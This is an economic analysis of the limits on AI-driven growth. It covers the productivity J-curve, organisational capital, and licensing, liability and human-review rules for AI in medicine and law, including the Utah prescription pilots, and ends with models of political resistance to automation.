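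An example shows both phases. An insurer has 100 workers, who each produce one unit of output a year. For two years it assigns 10 of them to rebuild the claims process, giving up 20 units of output in total. The new process then adds 5 units a year to output and needs two workers to keep it up to date.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers serving customers | 100 | 90 | 98 |
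| Recorded output | 100 | 90 | 103 |
| Unrecorded investment | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| True output | 100 | 100 | 105 |
| Workers plus services of the new process | 100 | 100 | 105 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| True productivity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year and rises by 14% in the third, but true productivity never changes. The insurer built an asset with its workers' time and now earns a 15% return on it after upkeep. If the new process added 10 units a year instead of 5, true productivity would also rise, by about 5%.

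### Estimates for software and computers

Since company accounts don't show intangible capital, Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from share prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, the excess may be the value of assets that the accounts leave out. For every dollar of research and development that firms had accumulated, their market value was about $1.90 to $3.00 higher. The researchers had no comparable company data for software and computers, so they assumed $10 of market value per dollar of these assets, slightly below an earlier estimate of about $12, plus or minus $4.

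With a multiplier, the error in growth depends only on recorded investment:

$$g_A^{\text{true}}-g_A^{\text{measured}}=\left(\frac{\lambda}{z}-1\right)\frac{zI}{Y}\,(g_I-g_K)$$

Here I is recorded investment in a type of capital such as software, K is the stock of that capital, and λ/z is the multiplier. If software investment is 2% of output and grows 5 percentage points a year faster than the stock, a multiplier of 10 means that official figures understate productivity growth by 0.9 points a year. The researchers' estimate for the end of 2016 was 0.86 points.

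Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) found that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official measures when they counted intangibles related to computer hardware and software. The paper's 2018 draft had put the figure at 22%, with roughly four times as much of it from software as from hardware. In that draft, software was still in the dip of the curve, but hardware investment had slowed, so official figures had begun to overstate growth, by about 0.2 percentage points in 2016. Research and development caused almost no error because firms had invested in it steadily for decades.

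These estimates depend on the accuracy of the $10 multiplier. A share price can also be high because a company faces little competition or because investors are too optimistic, and the method would count the extra value as intangible capital in either case. The correction also does not explain why US productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s. In the draft, the slowdown was 1.2 percentage points a year in the official figures and 1.7 after the correction, because hidden investment had also been large during the late-1990s boom.

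The pattern may be largely American. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied the method to listed companies in five countries between 2006 and 2020. They found that official figures understated US productivity growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year after correcting for software, and by up to 1.6 after also correcting for research and organisational capital. The errors in France, Germany, Britain and Japan were much smaller, and they suggest this is because firms there rely on American software and have been reluctant to reorganise. However, the researchers estimated each company's software from its industry average, and they replaced implausibly low country multipliers with the average for all five countries.

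AI could now be having a similar effect. US investment in data centres and their equipment is about 2.5% of GDP. If every dollar of it came with a dollar of unrecorded investment, and this unrecorded investment grew 30 percentage points faster than the stock, official figures would understate productivity growth by 0.75 percentage points a year. But nobody has measured the unrecorded investment, and AI companies' customers, who do most of the reorganising, don't own the data centres.

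### Losses and recovery in American factories

Share prices can't show whether a firm is patiently investing or just struggling. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined this directly in manufacturing in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, with help from the US Census Bureau. They used a mandatory 2021 survey of about 28,500 factories and a second data set that follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms. They studied older kinds of AI, such as machine vision that checks products for defects, rather than today's chatbots and agents. In 2021, 22.8% of factories used at least some AI, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

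The researchers scored AI use on an index and estimated what happens when that score is one standard deviation higher, a large but not extreme difference between factories.

| Comparison | Effect on total factor productivity |
|---|---|
| Factories in 2021, allowing for size, age, management and other technology | 1.3% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | 1.9% lower |
| Factories that used more AI only because they had the expertise | 44% lower |

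The third estimate is meant to correct for firms that expect to gain from AI adopting it first, which would hide losses among the rest. It uses managers' answers about whether a lack of AI expertise had held them back, and assumes that these answers are related to productivity only through AI use. Factories that did not report the problem scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use, and their output per worker was about 6% lower. Dividing the second number by the first magnifies it about twelvefold, which gives a huge loss per standard deviation of AI use. If those factories were less productive for any other reason, the division would magnify that difference too.

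McElheran and colleagues checked for this. In job shops, which make small custom batches, and in firms with a single factory, having the expertise neither led to more AI use nor was associated with significantly lower productivity. That is reassuring, but they apply the 44% loss only to marginal adopters, about 3% of factories, which were less digitised than most. An April 2025 draft by McElheran and colleagues put the loss at around 60 percentage points. A loss of 1 to 2% is the safer starting point for a model of the whole economy.

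Older firms did worse. Estimates for 2012 to 2017 imply that with a one-standard-deviation increase in AI, a five-year-old firm gained about 3%, a 25-year-old firm lost 2%, and a 50-year-old firm lost 4%. The effect changes from a gain to a loss at a firm age of about 13 years. Firms that were trying to enter new markets lost less than others.

The factory survey suggests why. In factories over 25 years old, AI led managers to drop practices that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary staff and making sure everyone on the factory floor knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that dropping such practices accounts for about half of the productivity loss in old factories. Factories of all ages also accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which are signs of real disruption. These results come from the same method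 as the 44% figure, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

The researchers can't tell exactly how long the losses last, because they don't know when each firm adopted AI and their performance data end in 2022. Firms that were using AI by 2017 grew faster over the following four years. Each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with an extra 0.8% growth in employment, 0.5% in revenue and 0.3% in output per worker. The average firm was probably still far from recovering in 2021, since the 0.3% gain is small next to the earlier 1.9% loss, although the two figures use different measures of productivity. The comparison also leaves out firms that closed, which makes the recovery look stronger than it was.

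### Why plants keep methods they have learned

An established factory has more to lose from a new technology than a start-up does, because its staff have spent years learning to get the most out of the old methods and much of what they know is useless under the new ones. Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe built their 2007 model of electrification on the idea that plants keep old methods because they have learned them.

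Suppose workers at a factory have learned to make 100 units a day with its old method. A new method would yield 60 at first and eventually 120, with a tenth of the remaining gap closing each year. Output would take 11 years to return to 100 units. If the factory's owner discounts the future at 10% a year, switching is a mistake, even though the new method eventually yields 20% more. The owner should wait until the new method would eventually yield more than 140 units a day. The owner of a new factory that would start at 60 units with either method should choose the new one immediately.

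Firms delay because what their people know about the old method is valuable. The delay will therefore be longer in an economy full of experienced firms than in one where most firms are young, which fits the age pattern that McElheran and colleagues found. A modeler also can't start every firm with the same stock of intangible capital, because an old insurer has plenty that suits the old method but not the new one.

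Fiszbein and colleagues found that electricity brought quick gains, which seems to count against this explanation because early adopters should have gone through a long slump. The explanation could still hold if the owners who would have lost the most by abandoning old methods waited to adopt. A study of adopters alone would then miss most of those losses.

### Bad statistics and real shortages

One claim is that official statistics leave out investment that firms are making. A separate claim, easily confused with it, is that firms don't have enough intangible capital, so AI that works can't yet produce much.

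If the first claim is true, better accounting would fix the problem. Statisticians would add the missing 10 units to the insurer's output in the first two years, and the dip would vanish from the productivity figures without any change at the insurer. A simulation has no missing investment to correct for, because its output is whatever the production function yields. The correction matters only when a modeler compares the simulation with official figures. If the model predicts productivity growth of 2% and the official figure is 1.3%, unrecorded investment rather than slow adoption might explain the difference.

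Better accounting would not fix a real shortage. The insurer's customers would still get 90 units instead of 100 for two years, and the new claims process would still take two years to build. Only a real shortage belongs in a growth model as a bottleneck. McElheran and colleagues interpret their results mainly as evidence of a real shortage, and poor record-keeping can't explain why half-finished goods pile up on a factory floor.

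In the 2018 J-curve paper's production function, firms give up some output whenever they invest, and the loss rises more than proportionally as they invest faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use this to explain why a firm can't quickly copy a successful rival's capital. But their market-value method measures these adjustment costs together with hidden assets, so a modeler can't take the 15.9% as a measure of the bottleneck.

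### An equation for organisational capital

In *GATE*, a digital worker produces output as soon as there is computing power to run it. To add the bottleneck, let Z be organisational capital, measured by the number of digital workers that firms are equipped to use. If N is the number that the available computing power could run, the number of usable digital workers is

$$U(t)=\min\{N(t),\,Z(t)\}$$

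and U replaces N in the production function. Organisational capital grows through investment and wears out as staff leave and software changes:

$$\frac{dZ}{dt}=I_Z-\delta Z,\qquad \text{cost}=I_Z+\frac{\varphi}{2}\,\frac{I_Z^2}{Z}$$

The cost comes out of output that people could otherwise consume or invest elsewhere. The parameter φ sets how much more firms pay to build Z quickly. If φ is 5 and a tenth of Z wears out every year, raising Z by 20% in a year costs 0.53 units of output for each unit of Z, while doubling it in a year costs 4.1 units, nearly eight times as much.

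Suppose computing power for digital workers doubles every year while Z grows by 20%. If there is initially enough for 1 million digital workers and firms are equipped to use 4 million, Z has no effect for the first 2.7 years. After that, usable digital labour grows by 20% a year, however fast the chips improve. By year ten there is enough computing power for 1,024 million digital workers, but firms can use only 25 million. Starting with ten times as much organisational capital would delay the limit by only four and a half years.

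Whether 20% is a reasonable rate depends on how much organisational capital firms start with. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that firms took five to seven years to get the full benefit of computers. A firm that began with a third of the organisational capital it needed and acquired the rest in six years would have increased that capital by 20% a year. If it began with a tenth, the rate would be 47%. Nobody knows which is closer for AI. Combining this equation with an adoption lag that already includes the time firms take to reorganise could count that time twice.

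As with an adoption lag, the planner in *GATE* has to know about the limit. Once Z binds, another digital worker is worth nothing, so a sensible planner would stop buying chips and spend the money on organisational capital. The model should therefore let the planner choose the growth rate of Z, with φ keeping that rate from jumping, instead of fixing it at 20%.

The strict limit is probably too strict. More computing power can make up for some lack of organisation. An agent that can afford to read every old claim file may cope with a badly kept database that would have defeated a cheaper one. A softer version is

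$$U=\left(\tfrac12 N^{\eta}+\tfrac12 Z^{\eta}\right)^{1/\eta}$$

where η sets how well computing power can stand in for organisational capital, much as ρ does between tasks. The strict limit is the extreme case in which η is minus infinity. The table starts N and Z at the same level and again lets N double every year while Z grows by 20%.

| | Growth of usable digital labour, year 1 | Growth, year 10 | Multiple after 10 years |
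|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | 20% | 20% | 6 |
| Soft limit, η = −1 | 50% | 20% | 12 |
| Soft limit, η = 0 | 55% | 55% | 80 |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 1,024 |

With η at −1, growth starts well above 20% but falls back to that rate by year ten, and the economy ends up with only twice as many usable digital workers as under the strict limit. With η at zero, growth never falls back to 20%. Whether η is below zero therefore matters more than its exact value.

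It is probably below zero for most established firms, because some parts of organisational capital have no substitute. An agent without access to the payment system can't pay a claim, however much computing power it has.

### Whether AI can build the intangible capital

The earlier formula for AI that speeds up its own adoption gave a single jump in speed. With a stock of organisational capital the gain can keep growing, because more digital workers are available to do the building each year. Suppose H people and N digital workers build it together:

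$$\frac{dZ}{dt}=B\,H^{1-\theta}N^{\theta}-\delta Z$$

Here B sets how productive the work is, and θ sets how much it depends on AI. This version leaves out adjustment costs. If H stays the same, Z eventually grows as fast as N<sup>θ</sup>. When N doubles every year, Z grows by 19% a year if θ is 0.25, by 41% if θ is 0.5 and by 87% if θ is 0.9. Z keeps pace with computing power only if θ is 1.

The equation assumes that digital workers can build organisational capital before the firm is equipped to use them. This is plausible for writing connecting software or training material, but less so for redesigning a claims process, which requires access to the records and to the staff who know how the work is really done. If digital workers need existing organisational capital to build more of it, U replaces N in the equation. In that case, once Z binds, faster chips do not speed up the building,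 and the growth of Z gradually slows if θ is below 1 and the number of people is fixed.

Firms may also be able to build some intangible capital once and copy it to their other sites. McElheran and colleagues estimate that factories without AI had about 40% higher output per worker when other factories in the same firm used it. The estimate comes from the same method as the 44% loss, so its size is not very reliable, but it suggests that some of what a firm learns at one site is useful at others. Copying between rival firms is presumably harder.

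AI can also destroy organisational capital. When managers of old factories brought in AI and stopped reviewing performance figures, they lost a way of collecting what the staff on the factory floor knew, and AI agents can't learn from that knowledge if nobody records it. A modeler could represent this loss by giving older firms a higher δ while they adopt AI. The limit would then take effect sooner, just as computing power was growing fastest.

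## Representing licences, liability and tasks reserved for humans

A firm may have the computing power and organisational capital to use AI but lack legal permission. In most of the United States, for example, an AI agent is not allowed to issue prescriptions because state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). *GATE* leaves such rules for later versions. Adding them requires more than one setting, because the law restricts AI in four ways that affect a growth model differently.

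### Four kinds of legal limit

Licensing laws restrict who may do a task. Someone who treats patients without a licence breaks the law, however good the treatment is. Software can't hold a licence, so AI may not do the task until a legislature or regulator makes an exception.

Other rules require a person to make or sign the final decision, though AI may collect the records and draft the answer. Georgia, for example, requires a licensed provider to approve any denial of care. The remaining human work can take an hour or a few seconds.

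Liability forbids nothing, but whoever uses the AI may have to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a human check costs h per case and prevents serious mistakes, each costing D, in a share q of cases. Dropping the check saves money only if

$$qD<h$$

If the check costs $5 and a serious mistake costs $100,000, q must be below 1 in 20,000. After n cases without a serious mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), so a firm would need about 60,000 such cases to show that q is low enough. Until then, its insurer will charge extra for the uncertainty, and the firm may keep a human reviewer even where no law requires one.

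Product approval restricts which tools a company may sell. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted certain software that advises clinicians, if the clinician can examine the basis for the advice. Removing the clinician can therefore turn an exempt tool into a device that needs review. In a model, approval is a fixed delay. If review takes two years, the AI in use is at least two years behind the newest.

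### Licensed jobs and reserved tasks

Licensing statistics seem the obvious source for estimating the share of tasks that the law reserves for humans. In surveys from the late 2000s, the economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found that 29% of US workers needed a government licence for their job. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which asks the question differently, finds that just over a fifth hold one.

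Both figures overstate the share of reserved tasks, because the law reserves only some of the tasks in a licensed job. Christine Sinsky and colleagues (2016) observed 57 American physicians and found that they spent 27% of their office day with patients and 49% on records and desk work. Some of that desk work, such as ordering tests, also needs a licence, but much of it doesn't. Many other licences cover physical work, such as cutting hair or wiring a house, and these don't limit automation until robots can do the work.

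Some people in unlicensed jobs hold roles reserved for humans, which creates a smaller error in the other direction. For example, many jurisdictions require company directors to be human.

If 22% of workers have a licence and the law reserves a third of what they do, reserved tasks make up about 7% of all work. The one-third is a guess, and nobody seems to have measured it across occupations. A modeler could estimate it by taking the task lists researchers already use to score exposure to AI and marking each task that a statute or licensing rule reserves. The estimate should weight tasks by pay rather than count them equally, because an hour of surgery adds more to output than an hour of cutting hair.

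### What Utah lets AI prescribe

Utah was the first US state to let AI renew prescriptions. In 2024 it created an office that can waive a state rule for one company for a limited time, which is known as a regulatory sandbox. Under the state statute, the office's agreements with companies can limit the number and type of users and the area covered.

In October 2026 the state went further and let AI from the company Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. The AI uses photographs of the patient's face and structured answers about their health to choose from a preapproved list of skin treatments. It may not prescribe pills or treat severe acne, and it turns away or refers anyone under 18 or pregnant. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives the starting price as $4.99 a month.

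Utah's pilot of AI-issued prescriptions loosens human review in stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. In the second stage, covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. After that, a physician checks a sample each week. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter first stage, in which two physicians approve each prescription. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a condition that should have made it stop. Nolla puts its agreement rate so far at more than 96%.

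On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its AI system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases, in which both asked questions and ordered tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. Simulated patients don't give muddled answers or miss appointments, so the margin in a real clinic could be smaller. Legal permission is much narrower than this capability, since the most that Utah allows is for an AI system to choose a skin cream. A modeler who used the capability share from Microsoft's study as the realised share would therefore have the model automate a large part of medicine that no US state has opened to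 AI.

The acne pilot relaxes only two of the four limits.

| Legal limit | Form in a growth model | In the acne pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to practise | Closes the task to AI | Waived for one company |
| Required human decision | Keeps some human time in each case | Loosens in stages |
| Liability | Adds a cost to each case | Unchanged |
| Product approval | Delays each new tool | Unchanged |

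Even in the last stage, each prescription is issued under a human physician's name and licence. The company must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure itself. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service.

Federal approval is the least settled of the four. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state sandbox can waive state requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether the acne software was a medical device that needed FDA review. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions in Utah. Its executives regard the software as part of the practice of medicine, which states oversee, and wouldn't tell ABC News whether they had sought the FDA's permission. If the FDA decides that such software is a device, the need for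 product approval could delay AI's use in a task that the state has already opened to it.

Permission is also temporary. An agreement in Utah lasts up to 12 months, and the state may extend it twice, so a company can count on three years at most. This shorter period raises the annual cost of integration. If connecting an AI to a clinic's records costs $120,000 and the interest rate is 5%, the cost is about $15,500 a year when spread over ten years, but about $44,000 a year over three. A clinic may therefore sensibly decline to use a capable AI that is currently legal, because the permission could lapse.

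Doctronic's refill pilot in Utah suggests that automation follows legal permission slowly. The pilot launched in January 2026, and in July human doctors were still approving every refill. The AI was due to move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 for each group of medicines and has removed two drugs from the approved list. Renewals account for roughly 80% of all medication activity (Medical Economics, 2026), so the potential scope is large, although the approved lists in Utah's refill pilots cover only about 20 to 200 drugs.

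Small trials can't settle the question for riskier treatments. If none of Nolla's 500 second-stage patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170. That may be tolerable for a skin cream, where serious harm is unlikely anyway, but not for insulin. Legion Health, another company in the sandbox, must show more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 refill requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Even if none of those 1,250 requests led to serious harm, that would rule out only rates above about 1 in 400. The state says it demands more evidence as the possible harm grows, so it will probably open the least dangerous tasks to AI first. *GATE* instead automates the tasks that are easiest for AI first, and those aren't necessarily the least dangerous.

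### Legal advice

US states restrict the practice of law much as they restrict medicine, though the boundary is less clear. Roughly, anyone may publish legal information, but only a lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's situation. A website can explain what an eviction notice is, but if it tells a tenant how to answer the notice she received, its operator may be practising law without a licence, which is a crime in most states. In 2023 the company DoNotPay dropped a plan to have AI coach a defendant through an earpiece during a traffic hearing. Its founder said state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution.

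These rules restrict a software company much more than a law firm. A lawyer may let AI draft the tenant's answer if the lawyer takes responsibility for it, so the rules in effect require the firm to have a lawyer sign off. They prevent a software company from selling the same answer directly to tenants.

England and Wales reserve far less legal work. The Legal Services Act 2007 lists six activities that need authorisation, including conducting litigation and speaking in court, and lets anyone give ordinary legal advice. So the same AI may be allowed to do a task in Manchester that it is barred from doing for a similar customer in Ohio. In 2025 the solicitors' regulator authorised Garfield AI, a firm that uses AI to pursue unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The client has to approve each step, the AI may not propose case law, and named solicitors are accountable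 for what it produces.

Utah and Arizona have opened other routes. In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court set up a sandbox for legal services, separate from the one for AI. It admits businesses owned by non-lawyers and some services that rely on software. Arizona has let non-lawyers own law firms since 2021, and the AI company Eudia opened a firm there under that rule in 2025. Human lawyers remain responsible for the legal work at Eudia's firm, as solicitors do at Garfield. In a model, these authorisations move a task from closed to open with a human's signature, so the task still requires a human.

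### A human therapist by statute

Illinois, by contrast, passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025), which bars AI from conducting therapy, making therapeutic decisions or holding therapeutic conversations with clients. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling and billing, and must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

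The Illinois law contains no performance test, so therapy would stay closed to AI even if an AI outperformed every human therapist in the state. Better models raise the capability share without changing this legal limit. In Utah, an AI can be given more freedom if it agrees with physicians often enough. A modeler should therefore treat the Illinois rule as a ceiling that lasts until the legislature repeals it, and the Utah rules as a delay whose length depends partly on how well the AI performs.

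### The limit on effective labour

Let s be the share of tasks that stay human by law, however capable AI becomes. The question is how much AI could then add. In *GATE*, the work done on all the tasks combines into a single quantity of effective labour, E, which equals the number of workers, L, before automation. If AI supplies unlimited digital labour to every other task and workers move freely to the reserved ones, the formula for closed tasks from the first section gives the maximum:

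$$E_{\max}=\left(s\left(\frac{L}{s}\right)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}=L\,s^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

If nobody can move, each reserved task keeps its original L workers, and the result is

$$E_{\max}=L\,s^{1/\rho}$$

which is lower by a factor of 1/s. With *GATE*'s default ρ of −0.65, the maximum multiples are as follows.

| Tasks reserved for humans (s) | Effective labour, workers move freely | Effective labour, nobody moves | Output, workers move freely, capital fixed |
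|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 59 | 12 | 14 |
| 10% | 350 | 35 | 45 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 140 |

The last column is lower because output also needs buildings and machines. If firms add capital until its ratio to output is restored, output eventually rises by the same multiple as effective labour. In an example in *GATE*'s parameter guide, unlimited labour on a third of tasks raises output 2.25-fold when ρ is −0.5. That figure is the multiple for effective labour, not output, and it assumes that no workers move between tasks. Under the model's default, in which workers move freely, effective labour would rise about 3.4-fold.

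The assumption that workers move freely between tasks is especially doubtful for reserved tasks, because the licence that keeps AI out of medicine also keeps out a claims handler whose job AI has taken. An American doctor trains for at least eleven years after high school, and a lawyer usually for seven. For tasks that need long training, the third column is therefore the better guide to the first decade after AI takes over the other tasks. A reserved share of 20% then limits effective labour to nearer 12 times its old level than 59 times. Workers can move much faster into reserved tasks that any human may do, such as confirming that a form is complete.

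An error in s has large effects too. With free movement, a modeler who set s to 22%, the share of workers with a licence, would get a ceiling of 47 times the original effective labour. Setting s to 7% would raise the ceiling to about 850 times. Neither ceiling would stop growth from becoming explosive for a time, but the economy with the higher s would reach its ceiling much sooner.

The value of ρ is even less certain. *GATE* uses −0.65, roughly the middle of a range of published estimates that correspond to values from −1.2 to −0.15. At a reserved share of 20%, a ρ of −1.2 gives a ceiling of 19, while −0.15 gives about 240,000. The estimates also measure how well capital substitutes for labour across the whole economy, not how well one task substitutes for another. Plentiful contracts may do little to make up for a shortage of surgery. Any single number from this formula would be hard to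 defend without showing the result for several values of ρ.

The formula also gives no dates. How soon the law starts to limit AI depends on which tasks it reserves. Suppose AI can do 60% of tasks and the law reserves 20%. If the reserved tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard, AI is allowed to do only 48%. If they are the hardest ones, AI is allowed to do the full 60%, and the law has no effect until capability passes 80%. The actual distribution is presumably between these two cases, because reserved tasks include some that are fairly easy for AI, such as authorising a drug refill, and harder ones, such as judging a murder trial.

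### When a signature takes seconds

One objection is that a task reserved for humans need not take much human time. Doctronic's co-founder hopes that AI will let doctors manage thousands more patients, according to ABC News. Suppose a consultation takes a doctor ten minutes and a review takes two. Human time per patient falls from ten minutes to four if two doctors review every prescription, and to an average of twelve seconds if one doctor reviews a tenth of them.

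To put this into the model, split the reserved share into s<sub>1</sub>, tasks that a human must perform in full, and s<sub>2</sub>, tasks that need only a share m of the old human time. If workers move freely, the ceiling formula still holds with s replaced by

$$s^{*}=s_1+s_2\,m^{-\rho/(1-\rho)}$$

With ρ at −0.65 the exponent is 0.39, so a task that takes a fifteenth of the old time counts as about a third of a reserved task. If the reserved share is 20%, cutting the time for all reserved tasks to a fifteenth raises the ceiling from 59 to about 890. Cutting it for only half of them raises the ceiling to about 160, because the other half still limits output. The objection is therefore strong where the law requires a signature but weak where it requires a human to perform the task, as in Illinois.

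Sign-off can become very quick. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, and lawsuits followed. Cases like this make legislators likely to ask for more careful review, which would raise m again. The physician who signs is also answerable for the result, and will want more time or more money as the number of signatures grows.

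### Moving to a more permissive place

Digital labour is easy to relocate, so AI companies can move their work to jurisdictions with looser rules. ABC News reports that Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI, and that legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that Arizona and Delaware also have regulatory sandboxes.

But most reserved tasks are tied to the customer's location. Nolla may prescribe only to adults in Utah, which has about 1% of the US population, and a doctor generally needs a licence in the state where the patient is. A tenant in Ohio has to answer an eviction notice in an Ohio court. Contract review for a multinational company can move more easily. If a quarter of reserved work could move to places that allow AI to do it, a reserved share of 20% would fall to 15% and the ceiling would rise from 59 to about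 120. That is a big increase, but the economy would still be well short of full automation.

### How fast rules change

The most serious objection is that governments will not forgo such large gains. The formula supports this up to a point. Opening a further 1% of tasks to AI raises the maximum effective labour by about 5% when half of all tasks are reserved, and by 14% when 20% are reserved. The pressure to change a rule should therefore grow as AI takes over the other tasks.

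Some rules have changed quickly. In January 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled that selling Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for drafting wills and other documents, amounted to practising law without a licence. Within months the state legislature exempted such software, as long as it carried a clear warning that it was no substitute for a lawyer. An official in Utah said that the state's commerce department "draws and redraws those lines all the time" (Fierce Healthcare, *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*). A 2025 bill in Congress would let federal agencies waive rules for AI developers for up to ten years, according to Hooper Lundy.

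Utah has also continued a pilot despite professional opposition. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of its medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic refills. The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill. It will not be able to make that argument once physicians stop reviewing every refill. About three months into the pilot, the state had no reports of serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

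A modeler can represent changing rules by letting a share θ of the remaining reserved tasks open each year. Once AI performs every task that is open to it, with unlimited digital labour, effective labour grows at the rate

$$g=\frac{1-\rho}{-\rho}\,\theta\approx 2.5\,\theta$$

if workers move freely, and about 1.5θ if they can't. The speed of legal change then sets the speed of growth, and faster chips add nothing. If θ is 5% a year, effective labour grows by about 13% a year. To reach the 30% threshold for explosive growth, θ would have to be a little over 10%, which means opening half of the remaining reserved tasks every seven years. If workers can't move, it would mean opening half of them every four years.

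There are not yet any data from which to estimate θ. Utah passed its law in 2024, the first AI refills came in January 2026, and every permission since then has an expiry date. Only the legislature or the agency that wrote the rule can make a change permanent. Over the longer term, however, licensing has expanded. The share of US workers who need a state licence has grown from about 5% in the early 1950s to more than a fifth, partly because states began to license more occupations. Setting θ above zero means assuming that AI will reverse that trend.

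## Letting political and labour resistance respond to automation

The rate at which reserved tasks open to AI, θ, can change over time. A fixed θ, like a fixed adoption speed κ, implies that voters, unions and professional bodies behave the same way whether AI displaces one worker in a thousand each year or one in ten. Resistance more plausibly grows with the number of people who lose from automation and fades as they find other work. Because automation and resistance then affect each other, a modeler has to calculate them together.

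Treating resistance as a fixed number is especially risky now because any estimate would come from a period when AI has had little apparent effect on jobs. In the Census survey last winter, almost all US businesses reported that AI had not changed their employment. Resistance measured in such a period shows little about how people would react to large job losses.

### Who resists, and when they can win

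Krusell and Rios-Rull (1992), in *Choosing Not To Grow*, explain resistance to new technology by the skills of voters. In their model, people live for three periods and must work with a technology for two of them to become managers in it. Managers earn more when more young workers join them. A newer technology draws young workers away, so managers and those training to replace them want to ban it. Young people vote to allow it because they have no skills to protect, and older workers who never specialised usually vote with them.

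Each age group is the same size, so if all the young vote for new technology, a ban needs the votes of more than three quarters of everyone else. The same economy can grow permanently or not at all, depending on its initial mix of skills. Krusell and Ríos-Rull's later paper, *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (1996), instead found long cycles in which successful innovators get the next technology banned until they leave the economy. Similarly, claims handlers who have built careers on supervising AI agents might later oppose agents that need no supervision.

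Voters also gain from automation as consumers. In the model in *Vested Interests and Resistance to Technology Adoption*, workers weigh lower prices against the cost of learning the new technology, and the age groups that lose on balance resist. A small minority can win by lobbying, as coalitions of skilled workers do in the model in *For Sale* (Bridgman, Livshits and MacGee, 2004).

Other groups already hold a legal right over how the work is done. Prescott and Parente (1997), in *Monopoly Rights*, model industries in which one coalition supplies all the labour or other inputs for a particular production process. Firms that use the process must deal with the coalition, and they end up using inferior technology inefficiently. Earlier studies estimated that monopoly reduces output by a few per cent at most, but in this model, ending the arrangement could roughly triple output with the same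 inputs. The threefold figure is meant to help explain why poor countries are poor, so it is not an estimate of how much American unions or professions reduce output.

Economic losers often fail to stop a technology, however. The Luddites, skilled textile workers who lost their work to machines, could not. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, add that a group strong enough to block a technology could usually do better by allowing it and taxing the gains. Such a group has a reason to block only if the technology also threatens its power. Their model has a monopolist who controls the government and faces a rival with a better technology. The monopolist blocks the rival if

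$$(p_B-p_A)\,R+\Pi-p_A X>C$$

where p<sub>B</sub> and p<sub>A</sub> are the chances of staying in power after blocking and after allowing the technology. R is the income from ruling, Π the profit from the old technology, X the tax the ruler could collect from the rival, and C the cost of blocking.

Suppose R is 100, Π is 20, X is 50 and C is 10. A ruler who is sure to stay in power either way allows the technology, because the left side is −30. If allowing it cuts the ruler's chance of staying in power from 90% to 50%, the left side rises to 35 and the ruler blocks it. Nobody can credibly promise to compensate rulers after they lose power.

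Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to nineteenth-century railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany 5,856 km, while the Russian empire had 501 km and the Habsburg empire 1,357 km. They argue that landowners stood to lose from industry in all four, but only the Russian and Habsburg rulers expected to lose power because of it. Acemoglu and Robinson call this explanation speculative, and the Russian and Habsburg empires were also poorer than Britain and Germany.

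By this reasoning, the claims handlers who lose their jobs matter less as a source of resistance than institutions whose authority AI would reduce. A medical licensing board is a modest example, since it helps decide who may practise. But a state can overrule its board, as Utah did over AI prescription refills.

These theories imply different equations for resistance. Under majority voting, resistance may have no effect until the losers become a majority, and then stop the technology completely. Under a monopoly right, resistance stays constant until the right ends. Where rulers fear losing power, resistance depends on how secure they are, so job losses alone do not predict it.

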